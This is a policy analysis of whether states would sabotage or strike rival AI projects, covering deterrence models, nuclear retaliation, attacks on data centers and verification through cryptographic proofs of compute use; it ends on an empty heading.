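Even a well-informed rival would have to decide how much automated research is too much. MIRI and Delaney both expect "salami slicing", in which the leading state takes many small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. Developers already use AI for research and will use it for more next year. They often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add abilities after training by giving the model better tools.

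The late steps in automating research matter most because they speed it up the most. Suppose AI completes its share of research tasks almost instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes twice as fast with half the tasks automated, ten times as fast with 90%, and a hundred times as fast with 99%. From outside, moving from 90% to 99% might look like a routine improvement. A rival that waited for full automation before acting would have lost nearly all its time to respond.

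Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly where the limit lies. Laws that require people to be "reasonable" also influence behavior. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which is probably more cautious because it does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft.

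These examples show that a threshold can be vague, but they involve acts that are hard to miss, such as a blackout or an aircraft entering the wrong airspace. A gradual rise in the share of research done by AI is harder to notice because it doesn't happen at a specific time and place. A vague threshold would therefore work less well against a recursion than against a cyberattack on the power grid, though it could still discourage a leader from moving as fast as possible.

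MIRI would set the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. A rival can watch for both, and would have years to react instead of weeks. But this would prohibit much commercial AI. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that transparency could support earlier red lines if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence. So the disagreement is partly about how much economic benefit to give up for a threshold that works.

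### How long the damage would last

Sabotage deters little if the victim can quickly repair the damage. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to one from before an attack. MIRI says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware varies more than those centrifuges did and belongs to many owners, so it is harder to disable with a single operation.

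Physical attacks would destroy more, but rapid growth in computing capacity would limit the delay they cause. Suppose a country's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate, and an attack destroys 90% of it but leaves chip factories and new construction intact. New deliveries would restore the original stock in less than seven months. After a year, the country would have 2.4 times its original stock instead of 3.3 times, a delay of about three months.

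The victim could also concentrate its surviving chips in one project. If its leading project had been using a tenth of the national stock before the attack, and at least a tenth survived, the government could give that project all the remaining chips and it would lose no capacity. Other companies would bear the loss. An attack meant to stop a race could therefore produce the centralized state project that the attacker feared.

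Destroying chip factories would do more lasting harm, but it would also hurt every country that buys their chips, perhaps including the attacker, and do little about chips already installed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that algorithms would keep improving after any attack on hardware. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a while but probably not halt it, because developers would eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced systems without large data centers.

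Hendrycks and Khoja want to delay a destabilizing project for some years, until governments can set up verification, rather than prevent it permanently. They point out that even unused threats would make a rival spend money on defenses instead of research. Sabotage could also leave a government unsure whether it could trust its own models, which Delaney thinks would make them much less useful militarily. Repeated attacks might cause a delay of years, but judging by the arithmetic above, a single wave of strikes on data centers would not.

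A delay may also be too small a loss to deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in an essay that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it might as well try. The investing state in Debs and Monteiro's game reasons the same way, since it loses only what it has already spent if it is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the rival would move on to more severe measures, and that a state that pressed ahead regardless would have revealed its intentions. But in that case, the threat of a wider conflict deters the state more than the threat to its project does.

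### Retaliation and the role of security

The attacker also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings as proof that ambiguous threats work. If they work, they can protect AI projects as well as restrain them, and should discourage China from sabotaging American data centers, at least on a scale that would matter.

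An escalation ladder is supposed to contain this danger, because covert cyber operations would come long before missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that these earlier options could stop working. A well-funded state project would have far better security than today's companies, might use many AI systems to find and fix flaws in its software, and could watch its staff and buildings closely. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer worked, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. A state that wrongly believed its rival was training its most advanced system in a particular data center might then consider striking that data center, at the risk of nuclear war.

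Better security can therefore make the situation more dangerous, which puts defenders of MAIM in an awkward position. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that the regime would need security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival governments to watch the work and sabotage it. Delaney lists a similar recommendation for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race: stop short of the highest of five recognized levels of cybersecurity. Any company would find it hard to aim for that range, and doing so would leave its most valuable product within reach of foreign intelligence agencies. A government would also have to explain to voters why it had allowed this.

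Making AI projects less vulnerable could be worse, however. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best models. This is a forecast, but it follows the same logic as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's warning, since a frightened state that can't sabotage or steal those models has to choose between violence and acceptance.

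Critics often compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, in which each side can retaliate after the worst attack the other can mount. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference in a formula. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of mounting the strike. Striking is worthwhile only if success is worth more than

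V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

With I at 1 and D at 100, a strike that works 90% of the time is worthwhile only if success is worth at least about 12. If the strike works 10% of the time, success has to be worth about 910. When a state's missiles are well protected, a strike on them is unlikely to work, so its enemy waits, and waiting is safe. In a race to human-level AI, the model assumes that the loser cannot strike back and that waiting leads to domination by the winner, or to ruin for both if the winner loses control of its system.

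Mazarr says that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because it depends on first strikes being useful, whereas the nuclear peace depended on their being futile. He and his RAND colleagues expect each side to study the other with near paranoia, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but deny that it is a flaw, since MAIM was never meant to rely on retaliation. States would disrupt a project because it threatened them, not in response to an attack.

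The worry that each side will rush to strike first is probably overstated for two leading AI powers. Their missiles and cyber units are located outside the data centers, so a state that lost its best project could still destroy its attacker's. Neither side gains much by striking first unless it can also protect its own sites. The worry is more serious for a state such as Russia, which has few large data centers to lose. It is also serious near the end of a race, because a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to block the attack. Mazarr calls this possibility a veto on the other side's strategy, and a rival that expected it would have a strong reason to act early.

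### Good detection without usable targets, and the reverse

MAIM and the proliferation model both rest peace on a credible threat. Debs and Monteiro assume that an attack always stops the program, however, while nobody can assume this about sabotaging AI. A small extension of their two-period game allows for failure. Let s be the chance that an attack works. The investing state holds back only if its rival is likely enough both to notice the program and to stop it:

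p × s ≥ 1 − k/Δ.

The rival is willing to attack only if s is greater than c/Δ. With the earlier values of 0.4 for the power shift (Δ), 0.1 for the program's cost (k) and 0.2 for the cost of war (c), s must be above 0.5 and p × s must be at least 0.75. The results below are illustrative.

| Chance of detection (p) | Chance that an attack works (s) | Chance that the state builds | Chance of an attack |
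|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 71% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 100% | 0 |

When detection and sabotage are both reliable, the state doesn't build and nobody attacks, as Hendrycks and his coauthors hope. Barnett and Scher reach the same condition without a model. They expect the regime to be stable only if states have a clear view of rival projects and a strong ability to sabotage them.

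If sabotage works but detection is poor, the state often risks building in secret, and its rival often attacks without evidence. About a quarter of these attacks hit a state that has built nothing. AI Frontiers warns of a similar situation.

If a rival can reliably detect an AI program but cannot sabotage it, the program still succeeds. The same happens when a war to stop the program would bring losses the rival is unwilling to accept.

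In the most violent case, sabotage works 60% of the time. An attack is promising enough to try but fails often enough that building is still worthwhile, so the state always builds and its rival always attacks. The balance of power still shifts in 40% of cases. Better detection makes no difference when sabotage works between 50% and 75% of the time, because the state would build even if it were certain of being attacked. Given how little anyone knows about sabotaging AI, a government could easily be in this range without realizing it.

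Sabotage with little downside widens the range. Suppose a covert operation lowers the rival's payoff by only 0.05 and has a 30% chance of stopping the program. The operation is worth trying because it reduces the rival's expected loss by 0.12, but the program is still worth building, so the sabotage and the program both continue. MIRI reports that this commonly happened in two tabletop exercises about an AI race, where the American and Chinese teams secretly sabotaged each other and both kept advancing at a slower pace. A few games are weak evidence, but they are consistent with this calculation.

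Punishment that goes beyond the project could restore deterrence. In the case with 90% detection and a 60% chance of success, an extra loss of about 0.1, the same as the program's cost, would be enough to deter the state. MIRI likewise concludes that MAIM would probably have to threaten more than AI projects, and warns that threats of punishment are usually less stable than threats that only make an action fail. Carrying out a punishment would also hurt the attacker more, which makes the threat harder to believe.

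### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, that would make attacks on AI pointless. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and the United States would use new AI capabilities with restraint so that it did not appear intent on subjugating others. The United States would also gather as much intelligence on foreign AI as it could, keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and above all prepare its society and AI industry to withstand attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor a resilient AI industry, together with defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They present this as an alternative both to winning the race and to slowing it down.

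In the extended game, resilience lowers s until attacking is no longer worthwhile, and keeping up with the rival makes Δ small. Both should reduce the risk of war. Mazarr's proposed restraint also addresses the uncertainty in Patell and Guest's model about how a leader would use its advantage. But he admits that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, and a promise not to attack is hardest to keep when the rival seems about to gain a large lead.

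Strengthening defenses gradually could be dangerous. A state may pass through a stage where its rivals still find attacks worth trying but the threat of attack no longer deters it, and a rival that sees the work under way may decide to strike before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat determined hardening as a sign of hostile intent. The risk would be lower if both countries strengthened their defenses at the same time and told each other what they were doing, though neither could check much of this without some form of inspection.

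Mazarr's plan also has to reconcile dispersing and concealing parts of the AI industry, so that no attack could destroy it, with learning as much as possible about what China is doing. If China dispersed and concealed its own industry, American intelligence would see less of China's program and have more reason to suspect a hidden one. Stronger walls, backup power and spare capacity at declared sites would avoid this problem, because they would make an attack less likely to succeed without making it harder for inspectors to count the chips.

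## Whether a better-informed rival would attack

A list of a rival's data centers helps an attacker but is rarely a reason to attack. The United States and China have known the locations of each other's main naval bases for decades, and neither has bombed one. Inspectors' findings about AI projects will therefore matter most when a government is already close to attacking for other reasons.

### Four sources of pressure

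*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines what would lead a government to attack preventively. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The paper considers how rapid progress toward AGI would affect peace between states, leaving aside whether developers can build it. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four variables in the paper's framework.

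The pressure to attack depends on the shift in power that leaders expect. It is greatest if they believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Clark infers that slow adoption would be good for peace. A country that has fallen behind can hope to catch up if armies and companies take years to put better AI to use, but not if AI systems improve themselves and change the military balance within months.

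Leaders also have to believe that an attack would work. Success is more plausible if reaching AGI depends on ever larger data centers and a few of them are indispensable, so Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant sites. They treat the risk of attacking as a separate variable, because a cyber operation and a missile strike on the same target can carry very different risks. Their last variable is whether leaders expect conflict anyway, either a war or extreme demands from a rival that has grown stronger. A government that expects to fight over Taiwan within ten years has more reason to act early than one that expects to get along with a more powerful neighbor.

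Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A plausible reason is that a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, whereas a state that already has AGI has seen what it can do and might use it to make the attack succeed.

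If they are right, the government most likely to misuse inspection data is the one in the lead. That is probably the United States at present, which gives China another reason to worry about opening its data centers. The danger would be greatest if the leader reached AGI while an inspection agreement was still working, because it would have a recent list of its rival's sites.

### What monitoring would change

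The next table applies the framework to verification. The judgments about monitoring in its last two columns are not part of the RAND paper.

| Variable | Pressure to attack is high when | What better monitoring could change | Likely effect on the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Leaders expect a large, fast and lasting shift | How big and how advanced the program appears | Lower if fears were exaggerated, higher if they were not |
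| Effectiveness of an attack | Progress depends on a few vulnerable sites | Knowledge of where those sites are and when to hit them | Higher, unless inspectors find backups |
| Cost of an attack | Quiet or precise methods are available | How much damage the attacker has to do | Higher for sabotage, little change for strikes on a nuclear power |
| Belief that conflict is inevitable | The rival seems bent on war or coercion | Evidence of whether the rival keeps its promises | Lower after years of compliance, higher after a violation |

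Monitoring is most likely to calm a rival when the rival's fears are mistaken. In early 2025, a government that had watched only chip shipments might have wrongly suspected a large secret project, and inspectors could have corrected that. But inspectors can't correct an exaggerated idea of what AI will do for an army, because that depends on engineering and military judgment.

Almost any detailed inspection makes an attack more effective. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, writes in a chapter of Kreps et al. that transparency about AI development may reduce a rival's suspicion and hostility but will also tend to increase its ability to attack. If an inspector finds that a country keeps copies of its models at six sites, however, the rival learns that bombing one of them would be pointless.

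### When a better target list tips the decision

An example with invented numbers shows why the starting point matters so much. Suppose a watching state would lose 40 if its rival gained a decisive advantage from AI, and a further 100 in a nuclear war, whether or not the rival's program survived. An open strike would stop the program 50% of the time with the state's existing intelligence and 80% of the time with inspectors' information. If the strike has no other downsides, the state will accept a risk of nuclear war until the expected loss from war equals the expected benefit of the strike.

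| Leaders' estimate that the program would bring a decisive advantage | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war, existing intelligence | With inspectors' information |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 5% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 18% | 29% |

Leaders who put the chance of a decisive advantage at 5% would refuse a strike that carried even a 2% risk of nuclear war, whether or not they had the inspectors' information. Leaders who put the chance at 50% and the risk of nuclear war at 12% would attack if they had the information and hold back if they didn't.

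Raising leaders' estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage from 5% to 50% increases the acceptable risk tenfold, while the better target list increases it by only three-fifths. In this example, a government's beliefs about AI therefore matter far more than what inspectors tell it about buildings. Monitoring would do the most good when it reassured frightened leaders. If inspections convinced them that the chance of a decisive advantage was 25% rather than 50%, the acceptable risk would fall from 10% to 8%, even though a strike had become more likely to succeed.

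### Why nuclear retaliation would remain possible

Whether leaders should fear a decisive advantage depends largely on nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape retaliation, a state with AGI would need either a surprise attack that eliminated its rival's arsenal or a near-perfect defense, and Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

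A disarming attack would have to find and hit submarines, missile trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. If the target had 100 hidden weapons and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the attacker would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there would still be almost a 10% chance that at least one survived.

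The defender can also make the attacker's problem harder at modest cost. It can build decoys, keep bombers in the air and choose routes by coin toss, which no amount of intelligence could predict without more information. Submarines are probably the hardest part of the problem. Some analysts worry that AI will make the oceans transparent, but Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) judges that physics keeps them far from transparent for now.

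A perfect missile defense would be similarly hard to achieve, because an enemy can add missiles and decoys or use weapons that change course unpredictably. If missile defenses became good enough, nuclear states could deliver weapons in other ways, such as by smuggling them. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly out of concern about American missile defenses. A cyberattack might temporarily disable a country's command systems. Fearon expects governments to respond by isolating those systems more strictly and using codes printed on paper.

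Economic growth would not cancel nuclear deterrence either. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an American invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would not bring the sudden leap in military power that might justify a preventive attack. In terms of the earlier models, he argues that the power shift Δ is smaller than many people believe and the cost of war c is very high.

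Fearon's argument has limits, some of which he states. It would fail if AI could control people's minds on a large scale. Smaller improvements in finding missiles could start a costly arms race or make both sides nervous in a crisis. An advantage in conventional weapons could also help a country take territory that its opponent values less than survival. Fearon mentions the possibility that China would try to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A government could therefore fear a real loss from a rival's AI even if it felt safe from conquest.

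The threat of nuclear war may also protect data centers less well than it protects capitals. Fearon compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more about the issue has an advantage. An invaded country nearly always cares more than the invader. But a state that bombs a rival's data center because it fears for its own survival may care more than the rival, which has lost an expensive building.

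### Leaders who don't believe in superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Leaders have no experience with superintelligence, and many are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack on a rival's AI program might fail. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

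However, disbelief may be an unreliable basis for peace. The same paper quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cites a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a program to acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Politicians use such language to win support for companies and budgets, and it does not show that they would risk a war. But it is no longer safe to assume that leaders have never considered the possibility.

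China might also prefer not to attack because it could profit from American research. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let American companies do the expensive pioneering, copy the results and put them to better use. Sabotage would damage that research, so spying would make more sense. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. Rendall and colleagues likewise see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence.

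Past rivalries also give reason to expect restraint. Mueller notes that hostility between states is common but wars between them are rare, especially in the past 80 years, because leaders usually avoid risks they recognize as large. He sees no reason why this caution should be less effective at preventing war over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous.

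### When fear might be enough

Some governments have gone to war over other threats because they thought the alternative was even worse. Mueller cites Japan, whose leaders went to war with the United States in 1941 for this reason. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI could plausibly feel the same.

Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war. They think a state might take such a risk again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were evidently improving themselves rapidly. This would be difficult to see from a distance, but inspectors, or monitors with access to records of chip use, might be able to confirm it. Their report could then persuade a government that had been hesitant about the risk to take it.

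The Cuban missile crisis involved both kinds of knowledge. American aircraft photographed the Soviet missile sites before the missiles were ready, which started the confrontation and showed planners where to strike. But General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy that an air strike could destroy at most 90% of the known missiles. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. He had other reasons, including the danger of Soviet retaliation in Berlin, but a complete and reliable target list would have strengthened the case for bombing.

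The speed of AI development could make caution harder. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage observes that the United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas about deterrence, open lines of communication and get used to each other. AI companies' relative positions change within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear forces might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information.

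RAND has tried to observe such reactions in its *Day After AGI* exercises. Participants play senior American officials, and a simulated national security adviser leads them through a crisis involving advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one scenario, Two Moonshots, participants who saw an advantage in being first wanted a more aggressive response. This fits Burdette and Demelash's framework, which also ties pressure to the expected benefit of moving first. The exercise is weak evidence about a real decision, because the participants faced no real consequences, and wanting a more aggressive policy is a much smaller step than ordering an attack.

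The findings create a dilemma for people who warn about AI, because the leaders who believe the warnings are the ones most likely to attack. Clark asks whether it is better to tell policymakers how powerful AI might become or to say little and hope for stability. He thinks most people would choose to inform them but admits that the case for doing so is not conclusive. Mueller recommends that the country in the lead avoid overselling AGI's military potential. The American government could try, but companies and investors get more attention on the subject and have commercial reasons to promise dramatic results.

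Keeping leaders ignorant would probably not work for long. If AI transforms weapons or research, they will notice, and a leader who learns of it suddenly may react worse than one who has had years to prepare. Governments can be honest about the possible gains and also explain why Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence would survive them.

### Whether ambiguity is worse than power

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes mainly from ambiguity, not from what AI can do. Her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes a "pre-AGI zone" in which governments know that powerful AI is coming but can't judge how advanced their rivals are, what they intend or what would provoke them. A state that can't tell a defensive measure from an offensive one will assume the worst and arm itself. Its rival then does the same, and each begins to fear that waiting will leave it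 weaker.

Kreps's remedy is for AI development to move quickly and in view of other governments, which would follow published test results, the scale of training and the amount of compute in use. Companies could still keep their model designs secret. She thinks that tracking compute, auditing hardware and monitoring patterns of energy use could let states signal restraint without intrusive inspections. She also thinks AGI, once built, could help by simulating how a rival might interpret a blockade or a sanction, though she accepts that such systems might repeat their users' mistakes or produce false answers that leaders trust too much.

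Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. The disagreement is partly about how much time there is. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of ambiguity. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, little of the ambiguous period is left to shorten, and governments will have trouble keeping up with accurate reports.

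Kreps's historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had crises over Korea, Berlin and Cuba. But uncertainty only partly explains those crises. In Berlin, the two sides understood each other's demands fairly well and disagreed about them. The Cuban crisis broke out because the United States discovered the Soviet missile deployment, which might have changed the military balance without any confrontation if it had gone undetected.

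Uncertainty can also hold governments back. According to *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which reproduces the summary of a RAND paper, uncertainty about AGI could increase the pressure to take preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks. In Bas and Coe's model of weapons programs, a lack of news can likewise lead a state to strike too early or to wait until the program has succeeded.

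Kreps's argument is most convincing when states are unsure whether a rival has a secret project. In Debs and Monteiro's model, this uncertainty produces mistaken strikes, and open information about compute would reduce it. Her argument is weaker once everybody knows that a rival is close to a breakthrough, because better information could then confirm the fear. The measures she prefers still have the advantage of revealing much less about the inside of a data center than an inspection would.

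### Quiet sabotage and open strikes

So far, "attack" has mostly meant an open strike that both countries would recognize as an act of war, but Mueller describes a much wider range of options. An attacker could target chip factories, power lines, AI models, or the researchers and investors behind them. It could use missiles, malware, saboteurs, assassins or propaganda. Mueller classifies these methods by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can identify the attacker.

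Nuclear weapons and strong conventional forces probably discourage open strikes a great deal. Nobody could bomb American data centers anonymously, and crippling such a large industry would take more than a few strikes. But Mueller is certain that attacks below some level of violence would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. An attacker that expects to stay hidden is also hard to deter with threats of retaliation, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

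Suppose a covert operation has a 20% chance of stopping the program. The attacker loses 1 by carrying it out and, in expectation, another 1 from the added 1% risk of nuclear war. If a decisive AI advantage would mean a loss of 40, as in the earlier example, the operation is worth trying when leaders think the chance of such an advantage is above 25%. An open strike that works half the time and carries a 10% risk of nuclear war is worthwhile only if they think the chance is above 50%. Many governments could put the chance between 25% and 50%, and they would choose sabotage but not an open strike.

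Inspectors' information could matter more for sabotage than for bombing, because a saboteur who wants a cooling failure to look like an accident needs to know how the controls work, who maintains them and when. If inside knowledge raised the chance of success from 20% to 50%, leaders would find sabotage worthwhile at any estimate above 10%. Better information therefore makes sabotage attractive to only moderately worried governments, which probably outnumber those ready for war.

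RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper by Burdette and Demelash, concludes that the probability of *war* is low. Covert sabotage could still be fairly likely. Mueller adds that defenses discourage an attacker only if trying has a downside.

Subtle attacks usually do less damage, so a state that stayed hidden might gain only a few months. It would also risk discovery, and a small conflict can grow. Mueller warns governments not to try a clandestine attack on a serious rival unless they are ready for the consequences of exposure. If the victim believed inspectors had supplied the information for the attack, it would probably expel them, and both countries would lose the monitoring that had kept them from fearing worse.

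Researchers disagree about how hidden cyber operations would affect the risk of a larger war. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had compromised its systems, so each side might think it had a good chance of winning. Fearon expects commanders to suspect that their systems have been penetrated, which would make them less confident about starting any complicated operation. He thinks this would mildly favor peace if both sides are about equally vulnerable. The outcome depends on whether leaders know they are vulnerable, and successful intruders try to keep them from finding out.

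### Iranian attacks on data centers in the Gulf

Open attacks on data centers have already happened. In March 2026, soon after Israel and the United States attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Amazon reported damage in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran's military later threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in the Emirates.

The attacks show how vulnerable commercial data centers are. A Shahed drone like those Iran used costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a large AI data center costs billions and needs uninterrupted power and cooling. Owners design data centers to survive equipment failures and bad weather, but few of the buildings have any defense against aircraft. These drones could not reach Virginia from Iran, but sites in allied countries near an adversary are much more exposed. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier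 AI data centers overseas* (2026) predicts that data centers will attract more attention from adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

Iran could find its targets without an inspection agreement. Amazon has sold cloud services from Bahrain since 2019 and from the Emirates since 2022, and the companies behind the Stargate site announced in 2025 that they would build it in Abu Dhabi. An inspector's list of sites like these would have added little to Iran's ability to strike them.

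Iran's strikes are much weaker evidence about whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AI program. Iran was already at war, so hitting another building added little to the danger it faced. In the earlier calculation, a strike can make sense when the added risk of nuclear war is close to zero, even to leaders who see only a small chance of a decisive AI advantage. Iran also had more ordinary reasons to strike, such as hurting American companies and putting pressure on Gulf states that host American forces. Destroying a regional cloud center would hardly have slowed the development of advanced AI in the United States.

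A war over Taiwan would resemble this case more than a preventive attack would. Mueller notes that either side in such a war might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or force concessions. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, partly because the island makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Inspection records could help an attacker choose targets during the war even if AI had played no part in its decision to fight.

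An episode from 1969 is a better comparison for preventive attacks between nuclear powers. That August, during border clashes with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear installations. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier and still had a small arsenal. The Soviet Union was far stronger and frightened enough to raise the idea, but it never attacked. Historians can't be sure how much the Chinese weapons influenced that decision, since Moscow also had to consider a long war with a huge country and an unfriendly American response. Today, China and the United States would each face a much larger arsenal than the Soviet Union faced then.

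## Ways to reassure a rival without helping it attack

A state that wants to calm a frightened rival has some choice about what to reveal. Detection knowledge provides most of the reassurance. Targeting knowledge mainly helps an attacker, and timing knowledge can either persuade a rival to wait or give it a deadline for attacking. A good remedy would let the rival confirm that no forbidden project exists without revealing where to strike, and would disclose only as much about progress as the rival needs in order to wait.

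### Warning instead of limits

In the most modest proposal, Daley imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance any training run above a certain size, and to ban only undeclared ones. Both could keep building stronger models, and each would gain some protection from surprise, which he calls reciprocal warning.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a secret training run is worth 5 to the country that makes it, and the surprise costs the other country 8 in emergency spending to catch up. If each country expects to be ahead half the time, it gains 2.5 on average from its own secrecy and loses 4 from its rival's, so both would agree to declare their runs. A country that expects to be ahead more than about 62% of the time gains more from secrecy than it loses, so it would refuse.

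National laws would require AI companies and cloud providers to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. Other countries that host advanced chips would also have to take part, or a developer could move its largest runs abroad.

An advance declaration supplies timing knowledge on purpose, so negotiators would have to take particular care to keep addresses out of it.

### How doubt leads to demands for access

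Suppose a government withholds the records of ten clusters because they are also used for intelligence work. Critics in the rival country point to those ten as the obvious place to cheat, and their legislature refuses to approve the agreement without access to them. The first government concludes that the inspectors wanted access to its intelligence clusters all along, and withholds more records.

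Daley thinks AI monitoring is especially prone to this loop because better analysis software also lets a rival infer more from each record. Stronger monitoring can therefore leave fewer terms that both sides would accept.

He would slow the loop by testing doubts before negotiators argue about them. Both sides would agree on a list of methods a cheater might use, measure how often the monitoring detected them, and let independent teams repeat the tests. A panel with security clearances could handle the sensitive parts to keep evasion methods from being published. Either side would then have to support any new demand for access with tested evidence.

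One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI negotiators can't wait that long, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially or in each country separately. Joint tests would make it harder for people who oppose any agreement to keep inventing technical objections, though the tests would not satisfy them.

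### A report without an address

Daley's main requirement is filterability. A monitoring channel is filterable if it passes on the finding about compliance and little else, and if the inspected state can check this. That state would need evidence of what inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told, not just a promise to ignore what they see.

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and every covered chip keeps a signed log of its work. Every few weeks, the owner seals the logs with a cryptographic commitment, which prevents the owner from changing them and anyone else from reading them. The owner's computers then produce a mathematical proof that the logs cover every chip in the agreed inventory and all the chips' working time, and that no run exceeds the limit.

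The rival checks the proof and learns only that the country has complied. The answer would be the same whether the country's largest run used 2 × 10²⁵ operations in one building or 9 × 10²⁵ across six. The report would not include addresses, starting dates or the number of runs.

Cryptographers call such a proof zero knowledge. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines this as letting a verifier check a claim without learning anything about the hidden data beyond what the claim itself reveals. Another goal in the paper is for checking to take much less time than the original computation, which would matter a great deal for training runs that last months. The paper's examples involve proving claims about medical records and molecular structures to employers and business partners, who are far less hostile than a foreign intelligence service would be.

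Even a yes-or-no answer can leak information if the rival may ask again with a different limit. Repeated questions could narrow down the size of the largest run, and 20 answers are enough to distinguish about a million possibilities. The agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance.

The proof also doesn't cover chips missing from the inventory, and it assumes that the listed chips keep accurate logs. Inspectors could test a random sample of the listed chips. If 1% of them kept false logs, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those about 95% of the time. The owner could bring the sampled chips to a neutral building so that inspectors wouldn't learn where the chips normally operate, but a cheater could then remove its tampering before the trip.

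A cheater might also divide one large run into several small ones, or spread it across companies and countries. The proof would then have to cover the total work on all related models, which would require defining "related".

Researchers have so far shown much less than this example requires. According to Daley, work on minimal disclosure has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that compute monitoring could do the same against a state. Baker and colleagues list some of what is still missing, including small computing clusters that both sides can guard and a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design. No protocol can limit what a rival learns from its own satellites and spies.

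### Joint bodies and combined figures

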